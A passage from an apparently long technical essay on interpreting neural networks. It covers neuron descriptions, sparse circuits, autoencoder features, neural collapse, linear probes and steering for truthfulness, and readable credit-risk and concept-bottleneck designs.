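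A unit's weaker responses can also mean something different from its strongest ones. One unit in the last group of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A description based on the images that activate the unit most would miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng instead fit a linear model that predicts a unit's activation over its whole range from a few named concepts. One of their formulas starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. An auditor can read these weights like those of any linear model with known inputs. But the weights describe the unit's behaviour on a set of test images, and someone other than the auditor chose the list of concepts.

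Current methods often give each unit several descriptions. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use a group of language-model agents. The first agent lists everything that the unit's strongest excerpts might have in common. Others split the list into single conditions and group similar ones. A last agent rewrites the description of each group several times, guided by how well earlier versions predicted the unit's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The ranges below cover four layers in each model:

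| Model | Concepts per unit | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting helped in every layer. Still, with a correlation of 0.5, these descriptions account for only a quarter of the variation in a unit's output. The number of concepts also depends partly on how the agents split and group the conditions. It seems safer to conclude that most of these units have more than one meaning than that a typical unit in Llama has five.

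### Splitting a unit without changing the network

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split the unit itself. Their method, tested on image models, uses the fact that different concepts tend to reach a unit through different earlier units. It works as follows:

1. Collect the image regions that excite the unit most.
2. For each region, multiply every incoming weight by the output of the earlier unit it belongs to. This gives each earlier unit's exact contribution to the pre-activation.
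3. Group the regions whose contributions have a similar pattern.
4. Create a subunit for each group, and give it the incoming weights that matter most for that group. Divide the remaining weights and the bias among the subunits.

Suppose a unit has the pre-activation 2 × eyes + 2 × wheels + 1 × shine − 1, and the method finds one group of cats and one of cars. The subunits could then be

cat subunit: 2 × eyes + 0.5 × shine − 0.5,

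car subunit: 2 × wheels + 0.5 × shine − 0.5.

The two always add up to the original pre-activation, so the network's output doesn't change for any input. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits had a single meaning about as often as, or more often than, features from the best competing methods, and that those methods usually change the network's output.

However, the exact sum doesn't show that this split is the right one, because any other division of the weights would also add up. The evidence for what each subunit means has to come from how coherent its images are, and the method forms the groups from strong activations only. An auditor can see from the subunits whether cats or cars excited the unit in a given image, but the next layer still receives only the combined output, so this unit alone doesn't give later layers that information.

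### When a few units control a behaviour

An auditor may care more about which units produce a particular behaviour than about what one unit means. Researchers call these units and the connections between them a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 gated units, about 459,000 in total.

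They started with subject-verb agreement. The model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". The researchers used four sentence templates, some with another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they used 300 sentence pairs to find the circuit and 40 to test it. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

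The researchers ranked the units with RelP, a method that resembles the local linear model of a ReLU network. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for one sentence and calculates the slope of the score difference with respect to each unit's output. Multiplying that slope by the change in the unit's output between the two sentences of a pair estimates how much the unit matters. The researchers kept the highest-ranked units and set all the others to their average outputs. They also tried the reverse, ablating only the highest-ranked units.

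With only about 200 units active, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb, and without them it lost almost all of it. This count treats the same unit at two word positions as two units. Circuits made of learned features, the usual alternative to units, were no smaller for the same performance.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier studies had found much larger circuits made of units. Those studies measured the layer's output after the outgoing weights had mixed the units together, which made the circuits about 100 times larger, and they used a noisier method to rank the units.

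In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP picked out 257 units, and the researchers selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's outputs by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Five of the six groups could change the model's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, changing the output of a single "say a capital" unit made the model name the state instead of its capital.

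These results show that a few units can control a behaviour, but not that each of them has one meaning. The agreement test used four kinds of sentence, and a unit that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural in those sentences could respond to something unrelated in a recipe or a computer program. The capitals circuit contains signs of this. One unit in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Ablation shows that these units matter for the answer about Dallas, but they may also have other roles elsewhere. The other 234 units also contributed to the answer, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

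An auditor can use a small circuit to identify which units to examine or change for one kind of input. To predict how the same change would affect other inputs, the auditor also needs to know what else those units respond to.

### Learned features instead of units

The main rival to the unit is a learned feature, usually found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the outputs x of a layer in the original model. It first computes a long list of features,

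f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

and then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of them. The list usually has many more entries than the layer has units, and training keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each feature is itself a ReLU unit with a flat boundary, but its inputs are the outputs of the original layer, and its training rewards it for being rarely active.

In the example with cats, cars and boats, a sparse autoencoder with three features could learn the three corners of the triangle and so recover "cat", "car" and "boat" from the two hidden units that mix them, as long as only one is present. If superposition is common in real networks, this is a strong reason to prefer learned features to units. Learned features also score higher than units on automatic tests of interpretability, and researchers have extracted them from some of the largest models.

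Arora and colleagues list several objections to autoencoder features. The features rebuild the layer's output only approximately, so the auditor has to account for an error term that nobody can interpret. A feature for a broad concept may split into several narrower ones, or fail to respond in cases that another feature has taken over. The autoencoder also has to be retrained when the original model changes. The model's own units have none of these problems. Some researchers avoid choosing between units and features by training models with few non-zero weights.

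Shabalin and Piotrowski compared units with the features of 13 published transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They found that many of the features were copies of single units, with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. In four Gemma 3 models, about two-thirds of the way through the network, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the features but 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

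Features that weren't copies of units were less reliable. When the researchers trained a transcoder with a million features twice, changing only the random start, about 22,000 features appeared in both versions, and roughly half of those were copies. The layer had 10,240 gated units, or 20,480 counting positive and negative outputs separately. They also compared the slopes of the transcoder's output with the original layer's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The full transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the copies alone, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

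Learned features picked out fine detail better than units did. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the unit in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. The text contained it for 76% of the pairs with transcoder features and for none with units. The advantage depended on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features succeeded for 22% of the pairs with one training method and under 3% with another.

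They also tested how easily a language model could tell two units apart. The model saw ten excerpts that activated each unit and had to decide which unit a new excerpt activated. It distinguished units about as well as learned features when the excerpts were the ones that activated them most strongly, but clearly less well than learned features when the excerpts came from the whole range of activation. This fits the results for image models, where a unit's weaker responses could have a different meaning from its strongest ones.

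In one small example, three units in a layer of Gemma 3 4B respond when the model translates the Russian word for "red", but each also responds to other things. Learned transcoder features that combine two to four units respond to red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model uses such combinations. They advise researchers to compare learned features with the strongest units in the layer, and to look most closely at features that reappear when the transcoder is retrained and match the original layer's calculations.

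## Reading the output unit and fitted probes

The last unit of a deep classifier needs no guessed description, because the training data contain a label for it. If the network predicts default, its output unit computes

z = v·h + c, p = σ(z),

where h is the list of outputs from the final hidden layer. This is exactly a logistic regression with h as its inputs. Its boundary is flat when plotted against h, and z is the log-odds of default. An auditor can therefore go back to the methods for a single unit, except that the inputs now have numbers instead of names.

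### Which steps of the audit still work

Raising the output of hidden unit 17 by 1 adds v₁₇ to the log-odds for every borrower. The auditor can still choose the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake, and correct the bias c if the training data contained too many defaulters. For each borrower, the log-odds are exactly c plus the sum of each hidden unit's output times its weight, so the auditor can list which hidden units raised the estimate and by how much.

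The check on totals also works here if training reached the minimum of an ordinary cross-entropy. In that case, the errors multiplied by any hidden unit's output also add up to zero. The auditor can also freeze the earlier layers and refit the output unit. With h fixed, the loss is bowl-shaped again, so the new weights should match the old ones unless training stopped early or penalised large weights.

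But deep networks often separate their training cases perfectly, and then no finite weights are best. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, restate a theorem for this situation. If h stays fixed, further training almost always turns the weights towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side.

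The steps that rely on knowledge of lending fail here. A credit officer can judge whether one late payment offsets three and a half years of history, but knowledge of lending doesn't help anyone judge whether one unit of h₁₇ offsets two units of h₉. Raw weights are also hard to compare, because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation, as in the lender's audit, solves that problem within one network. It doesn't help with advice to borrowers, who can't change a hidden output directly, and the nearest point on the boundary may be one that no borrower's records can produce.

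A network with more than two classes has one output z for each class and makes each class's probability proportional to e^z. The log of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is then (v₁ − v₂)·h + c₁ − c₂, so every pair of classes has its own logistic regression and its own flat boundary.

### Fisher's discriminant inside the network

The Gaussian check also applies to h. In *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, Bishop applies the earlier argument for a sigmoid to the distribution of the hidden outputs. *Learning ELM network weights using linear discriminant analysis* (2014) covers networks with fixed random hidden weights. Instead of training the output weights, it uses Fisher's method to compute them from the class means and shared covariance of the hidden outputs.

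When the hidden layer does learn, it can end up maximising a discriminant criterion without anyone having asked for one. Webb and Lowe (1990), in *The optimised internal representation of multilayer classifier networks performs nonlinear discriminant analysis*, studied networks with linear outputs and squared error. Each class has one output, whose target is 1 for cases in that class and 0 for the rest. Let μ_c be the average of h in class c, μ the overall average, Σ_T the covariance of h over all cases, and Σ_B the covariance of the class means. For C equally common classes, the best output weights for class c, as Papyan and colleagues restate them, are

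w_c = (1/C) Σ_T†(μ_c − μ),

where † means the inverse, or the nearest substitute if Σ_T has none. Fisher's formula has the same form but uses the covariance within the classes. Substituting these weights into the squared error gives an average per case of

E = 1 − 1/C − (1/C) Tr(Σ_B Σ_T†),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Since C is fixed, the hidden layer can reduce the error only by increasing Tr(Σ_B Σ_T†), which measures the spread of the class means relative to the total spread.

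With two classes, this trace equals Δ²/(4 + Δ²), where Δ is again the distance between the class means in standard deviations of the best score. The trace rises whenever Δ rises, so the hidden layer maximises Fisher's criterion. For the lender's card data, with Δ = 1.67, the trace is 0.41 before any hidden layer changes the inputs.

In the first XOR network, the hidden layer raises the trace from 0 to 1, its maximum for two classes. The trace is 0 on the raw inputs because the two classes have the same mean. The hidden layer moves both "yes" cases to about (1,1) and the "no" cases to about (0,1) and (1,0). The class means are then (1,1) and (0.5,0.5), and the "no" cases don't differ along the line between them.

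The criterion's drawback for an auditor is that it gives no reason for single hidden units to have separate meanings, since its value stays the same if we multiply the hidden outputs by any invertible matrix. It describes how well the whole layer separates the classes, and researchers still use related measures for this. *Power law scaling for classification accuracy in physical neural networks* (2026) divides the spread between classes by the spread within them. In its illustration, the clusters whose centres are further apart score lower, 1.4 against 4.8, because they are also much wider.

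### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues found a stronger pattern in networks trained with cross-entropy. They trained 480 image classifiers, using three standard designs and seven datasets, and kept going long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. In this late phase four things happened together, which they call neural collapse:

1. The final hidden outputs of each class shrank towards the class mean.
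2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles. The cosine of each angle approached −1/(C − 1), which means 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten.
3. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
4. The network came to choose whichever class had the mean nearest to h.

They also proved that the last two follow from the first two, both for Webb and Lowe's weights and for the boundary with the widest margin.

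For two classes, the final boundary becomes the plane halfway between the class means and perpendicular to the line joining them, so an auditor can work it out from the two means. The trained weights then point along the difference of means, so the filter and the pattern coincide and the last layer has no suppressors.

That makes the output unit very easy to read, but the auditor learns little from it because the earlier layers have already done all the sorting of borrowers. A fully collapsed network would also give every defaulter in the training data the same probability, so it couldn't rank them by risk. Real loan data would normally prevent full collapse, because two borrowers with identical records have the same h even if only one of them defaulted.

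The experimental conditions favoured collapse. The classes were equally common, training lasted 300 or 350 passes through the data, a penalty discouraged large weights, and the researchers did not use the random image alterations that many developers use. Even so, the collapse was far from complete on hard tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

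Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps on new cases. Papyan and colleagues reported a median gain in test accuracy of 0.35 percentage points during the late phase, although accuracy fell for two of their three ImageNet networks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a network could collapse on its training images without collapsing on test images, and that in several settings greater collapse was associated with worse test performance. An auditor should therefore measure the class means and spreads on new cases.

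Theory now covers more modern networks. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the best possible weights for ResNets and for transformers, the type of network behind language models, produce a nearly collapsed final layer, and that the collapse becomes more exact with depth. Their proof assumes that classes are equally common and that identical inputs have the same label, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find those weights.

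The training method strongly affects whether a network shows neural collapse. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in about 3,900 training runs. Adam and AdamW differ mainly in how they shrink large weights. Adam adds the penalty to the gradient before it rescales each step, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. Networks trained with Adam often collapsed, but those trained with AdamW, a common choice for language models, did not. In one comparison, the mismatch between output weights and class means ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. Two runs could reach almost the same training loss with clearly different amounts of collapse, so an auditor can't infer the geometry from the loss.

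The third part of the pattern can fail when classes are unequal in size, as they normally are in lending. According to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026), each class can still shrink to its mean, but the output weights need not line up with the means. Averaging the loss within each class and then across classes restores the alignment at the minimum. This amounts to training on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers, so the lender would need to correct the bias afterwards.

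### Language models keep their spread

A language model also ends in a classifier, with one class for each possible next word or piece of a word. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that none showed neural collapse. Variance among contexts followed by the same word made up 79% to 91% of the total variance near the output in 13 of the models, and 69% in the other.

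Abrahao argues that this spread is stored information about the context, not a sign of unfinished training. If the context helps decide between similar words, mapping all the contexts for those words to one point would lose information the model needs to choose between them. Abrahao proves a minimum spread only for the binary case. Abrahao also warns that the average cosine between class means is no evidence of collapse, because it is exactly −1/(C − 1) for any C class means that are equally long after we subtract the overall mean. The auditor has to check how much the individual angles vary.

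Collapse did occur in small synthetic languages where every context had exactly one correct answer. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) describes one such language with eight answers, such as "red circle" and "red square". Nothing in the training data indicated that these two were related, but early in training the models still grouped contexts by colour and shape. With more training, the larger models moved towards equal distances between all eight answers, and the grouping faded from the last layer. It could remain visible in earlier layers, so an auditor interested in colour would do better to look there.

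### Fitting a probe to a middle layer

A middle layer has no label of its own, so an auditor supplies one by fitting a probe. The auditor picks a property, such as whether a statement is true, labels a set of examples for it, records the layer's outputs h for each example, and fits a new sigmoid unit to predict the labels from h. The original network doesn't change. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers popularised the method in the mid-2010s to test whether a layer's outputs revealed properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

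The fit is less stable than the lender's regression, because a layer in a language model has thousands of outputs and the auditor may have only a thousand examples. The classes are then usually separable, and the within-class covariance S has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by adding a constant λ to the diagonal of S:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹d,

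where d is the difference between the class means and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If S has an inverse, a very small λ gives Fisher's direction. A very large λ gives the direction of d, which ignores the spread within the classes. Logistic regression, given enough data and Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, agrees with Fisher.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared such directions in LLaMA-2 language models. They used simple statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", half of which might pair a city with the wrong country, and read the layer's outputs at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. Replacing a false statement's outputs at that point with those from a true statement made the model more likely to label the false statement "TRUE", which suggested that the outputs there held information about the statement's truth.

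In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the difference of means classified new kinds of statement about as well as logistic regression. Whatever the method, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

The methods differed more when Marks and Tegmark used the directions to change the model's answer. They scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score from the average false statement's to the average true statement's. They then added it while the model read false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it did false ones.

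| Training text for the probe | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
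| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the difference of means was far more effective than logistic regression. In the larger model, the gap was often small, and logistic regression did slightly better when directions trained on the city data were used in reverse, from true to false.

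### Why the best detector can be a poor lever

The card example shows how two directions can classify similarly but have different effects when used to intervene. Let the balance and spending be two outputs of a middle layer. The classes differ by d = (1, 0), while Fisher's direction is (2.78, −2.22). Adding (1, 0) raises Fisher's score by 2.78. The step along Fisher's direction that raises the score by the same amount is (0.61, −0.49). If the later layers respond only to the balance, this second step has just 61% of the effect of the first, because part of it changes spending instead.

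Sadeghi and Becker tested this on two properties, truthfulness and whether a review was positive, in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied λ to move gradually from the Fisher end to the difference of means, and compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. Detection was best when λ was near the average variance within the classes, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

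For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For reviews, the two did about equally well, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or vanished when the researchers used matching texts for detection and intervention, so it seems less dependable than the gap for truthfulness.

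When the classes barely overlap, the choice between logistic regression and the difference of means may hardly matter. The 2026 paper *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared the two methods' directions for honesty and compassion in two models. Their average cosine was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of the four cases, and 0.80 in the fourth, where the classes overlapped more. An auditor can calculate the same cosine before deciding whether one direction will serve both purposes.

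### Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can detect a property with perfect accuracy even when that property has no effect on the output. Suppose the lender's final hidden layer has two units with output weights v = (3, 4), and homeowners differ from other borrowers only along the direction (4, −3). A probe along that direction can detect homeowners, but moving a borrower along it leaves the log-odds of default unchanged, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. In the final layer, this calculation is enough to show whether a direction affects the output. In earlier layers the auditor needs an experiment, because the later units may respond differently to the same change for different borrowers.

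A failed probe is not conclusive either, since a single sigmoid unit can't read XOR even from the two inputs that determine it.

Control tasks help check whether the probe has learned the property by itself instead of finding it in the layer. The auditor assigns meaningless labels, for example by putting each word in group A or B at random, and trains a second probe to predict them. If the original probe is 95% accurate and the control probe 90%, the original result is weak evidence that the layer encodes the property, since a probe with thousands of weights can memorise words. A control accuracy near 50% would make the 95% more convincing, but it wouldn't show that the network uses the property.

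Marks and Tegmark included a control to distinguish truth from likelihood. In negated statements about cities, truth and likelihood tend to be opposed, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the 70B model considers "France" the most likely country. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some statements of this kind, so the truth probes seem to detect more than plausibility. Yet the table shows that the difference of means from the same text had a large effect on the 13B model's answers. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements in that test, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain the result. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the output, but the direction may still represent something other than what its label says.

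Removing a direction tests whether the network needs it. The auditor replaces h with

h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w,

which makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every input, and watches whether the network's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the property may still be available along other directions. Sadeghi and Becker mention erasure methods that remove several directions, or everything a linear classifier could use.

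Any intervention also needs a comparison with a random one, since a large enough disturbance changes many answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models along an "unknown" direction, which they calculated from general-knowledge questions that the models had failed to answer correctly in six attempts. This raised the share of inconsistent wrong answers that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect on unrelated text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The models already declined to answer most of the failed questions, so the "unknown" direction may represent declining more than not knowing. Steering along it also changed only 2% to 5% of the wrong answers that the models repeated consistently, which are the errors an auditor would most want to catch.

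## Building stacks whose units can be read

Probes and written descriptions are ways to find meaning in a network after training. A developer can also make hidden units readable from the start, by training each hidden unit on its own label or by limiting how many connections it has. Either approach restores some of the five conditions that make a single unit readable, but both have drawbacks.

### Ten credit models feeding an eleventh

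Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a small stack of sigmoid units for FICO's home-equity credit data. They call it a two-layer additive risk model. They sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups of one to four related inputs, which they call subscales. One group, for example, contains three inputs about the age of an applicant's credit accounts. Each group k has its own sigmoid unit, which predicts default from that group alone:

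r_k = σ(b_k + Σ f_p(x_p)), summed over the inputs p in group k.

An eleventh sigmoid unit combines the ten predictions:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀).

Each f_p turns an input into points, as in a scorecard. One input is a risk estimate from an outside source, where a higher number means a safer borrower. An applicant gets 0.782 points if the estimate is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. Everyone with a recorded estimate also loses 1.094 points. An applicant with an estimate of 33 therefore gets 1.799 points, and one with an estimate of 78 gets −0.326.

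For inputs whose direction of risk is known, training doesn't allow negative points for the steps. The weights α_k can't be negative either, so a lower outside estimate can never reduce the predicted risk, whatever the applicant's other inputs are. An ordinary network doesn't guarantee this, and Chen and colleagues warn that it could rate someone as riskier for having a longer credit history.

The developers first fit each of the ten units to the default records as a separate logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. They then fit the eleventh as a logistic regression on the outputs of the ten. Each stage has a bowl-shaped loss with a single best solution, so the data determine the hidden weights as firmly as they determine those of a lone unit. The developers can also adjust all the weights together afterwards, but a single best solution is then no longer guaranteed. In an earlier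 version, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), training for the accuracy of the groups and the whole model together gave almost the same results as training the groups separately.

Each hidden unit now has a label. The unit's output estimates the probability that an applicant will default, given only that unit's group of inputs. An auditor can compare this estimate with the lender's records. Before any joint adjustment, the check on totals also works for each unit.

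### Scoring one applicant

Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, rebuilt the model and published every score for one applicant:

| Group of inputs | Default risk from this group | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside risk estimate | 0.826 | 1.566 | 1.293 |
| Age of accounts | 0.469 | 2.527 | 1.184 |
| Accounts in good standing | 0.451 | 2.156 | 0.973 |
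| Number of accounts and serious arrears | 0.443 | 0.359 | 0.159 |
| Missed payments | 0.685 | 2.545 | 1.743 |
| Instalment loans | 0.527 | 0.913 | 0.482 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 0.317 | 3.004 | 0.953 |
| Revolving balances | 0.650 | 1.924 | 1.251 |
| Heavily used cards | 0.649 | 0.987 | 0.641 |
| Accounts with a balance | 0.611 | 0.296 | 0.181 |

The scores add up to 8.86. The final probability is 0.615, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.47, so the bias is about −8.39. The model therefore classifies the applicant as high risk.

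We can follow one input through both layers. The applicant's outside estimate is 61, which earns 2.99 points in this version. Adding the unit's bias of about −1.43 gives 1.56, so the unit's output is σ(1.56), or 0.826. An estimate of 81 would earn no points and reduce the output to 0.19. The group's score would fall from 1.29 to 0.30, the final log-odds from 0.47 to −0.52, and the probability of default from 0.61 to 0.37. Bertossi and colleagues confirm that this change reverses the decision.

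The log-odds would fall by the same 0.99 for any other applicant whose estimate rose from 61 to 81, because the groups' scores are added together. Within a group, the effect of one input still depends on the others, since they share a sigmoid. An auditor can account for this by tabulating each group separately, which is manageable because each group has at most four inputs.

A summary of the model can mislead even when every number is visible. Chen and colleagues explain a high-risk rating by taking the two groups with the largest scores, then listing the inputs that added the most points in each. For this applicant, two inputs about missed payments come first. According to Bertossi and colleagues, changing either one alone would not reverse the decision, but changing the outside estimate would. Chen and colleagues rank scores by their size rather than by how far they could fall. Among the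 1,020 applicants whom the rebuilt model rated as high risk, the outside estimate never came first on their list, but it was the second most common top reason when Bertossi and colleagues ranked inputs by the effect of changing them.

The auditor also can't see how the outside source calculated its estimate, because the table shows only how the model uses it. A readable design isn't enough if its details are missing. Bertossi and colleagues had to rebuild the model from their best understanding because the published description was incomplete and the online demonstration didn't seem to match it.

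### What the extra layer adds

Chen and colleagues compared their model with many others by training on nine-tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, ten times over. "Steps" in this table means that they first converted the inputs into yes-or-no questions such as "is the estimate below 64?":

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | Steps | 73.8% | 0.806 |
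| Single-layer version | Steps | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | Steps | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer sigmoid network | Steps | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Eight-layer sigmoid network | Steps | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | Original | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| Two-layer sigmoid network | Original | 68.4% | 0.750 |

The readable stack was at least as accurate as the ordinary networks, but stacking added almost nothing on these data. The stack was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its single-layer version, while accuracy varied by about two points from one test set to another. Most of the improvement came from the steps, which raised the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.2 points.

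Chen and colleagues prefer two layers because each group gets its own risk estimate, which a credit officer can discuss separately. An auditor might reasonably prefer the single layer, where every answer has a constant effect on the log-odds.

Sudjianto and colleagues trained the ordinary network they unwrapped on the same source data. Its 7,423 local models contain about 267,000 weights and biases, compared with 186 in the rebuilt additive model, which has 165 yes-or-no inputs. The unwrapped network's average AUC was 0.800 and the additive model's was 0.806, but the two studies prepared the inputs differently and used different test splits, so this small gap doesn't establish which predicts better.

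Restricting the signs of weights could raise the error more on other data. In the card example, spending received a weight of −2.22 because it cancelled noise in the balance. If the lender required that higher spending never reduce the predicted risk, the best permitted weight would be zero, and the error would rise from 20% to 31%.

The design also depends on inputs that already have meanings. The 2018 version of the paper points out that FICO's columns came with a good representation, so the model did not have to construct one, and that most methods perform about equally well on such data. The design does not suit photographs, because nobody can sort their pixels into ten meaningful groups and predict the outcome from each.

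### Hidden units with named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a design for such inputs. An ordinary deep network first turns the image or text into a list of numbers h. A layer of concept units then predicts properties that people have named and labelled in the training data, and the output unit uses only those predictions:

c_j = σ(w_j·h + b_j), y = σ(v·c + b).

Each concept unit resembles a probe, but the output is computed only from the concept units. The weight v_j therefore gives the concept's effect on the log-odds, without a separate experiment to check whether the network uses that concept. The output unit again has inputs with known names, but the layers that produce h are as hard to read as before, and someone has to label every training case for every concept.

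Accuracy depends on whether the list of concepts is complete. Suppose a network reads applicants' bank statements and has one concept unit, "steady income". Half of the steady earners gamble heavily, and 18% of those gamblers default, against 3% of the other steady earners. If the output unit receives only a yes or no for steady income, it must give both groups the same probability of default, about 10.5%. The lender can avoid this loss of accuracy by adding gambling as a concept, but only if it has labels for gambling.

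Training may instead get around the restriction. Suppose the concept unit outputs 0.95 for steady earners who don't gamble and 0.75 for those who do. Both outputs are above 0.5, so the unit classifies every steady earner correctly. With a weight of −10 and a bias of 6, the output unit then gives default probabilities of 0.03 and 0.18. These predictions are accurate, but the "steady income" score also carries information about gambling.

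Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as information outside the chosen concepts and notes that it impairs both interpretation of the model and intervention in it. In the example, a loan officer who sees a gambler's score of 0.75 might correct it to 1, since the gambler does have a steady income. The estimated risk would fall from 18% to 2%, although the officer had learned nothing new about the gambler.

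*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures of leakage. The first compares how much information a concept's predicted score carries about the final label with how much its true value carries. The second compares how much information two concepts' predicted scores carry about each other with how much their true values carry. In one training run of each design, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and 0.012. Concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers instead of one score, did worse, at 0.098 and 0.024. An energy-based design scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from the concepts. Low leakage is therefore not evidence that the named units explain the decision.

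The simplest fix is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before the output unit receives it. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 then both become 1, and the network loses the accuracy that came from the difference. Another fix is to add unlabeled hidden units to carry the extra information. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this among the proposed remedies, but the auditor again has to discover what those units mean.

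A newer approach penalises the network during training for passing more information than necessary from the input to the concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that two such penalties reduced leakage substantially, even after the researchers removed a large fraction of the concepts. It also reports higher accuracy than existing methods for both the concepts and the final classes. If this holds more widely, making concepts readable need not reduce accuracy. But a penalty can't supply a fact missing from the list of concepts, such as gambling in the lender's case.

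Not everyone regards leakage as a fault, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows. In the example, the leaked information improved the prediction, which is one reason to accept it. That may be enough for a lender that only wants accurate forecasts, but an auditor who wants to know what "steady income" means in the model still has to measure the leakage.

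### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Nobody can list in advance all the concepts a language model needs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore left the hidden units unlabelled and restricted their connections. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

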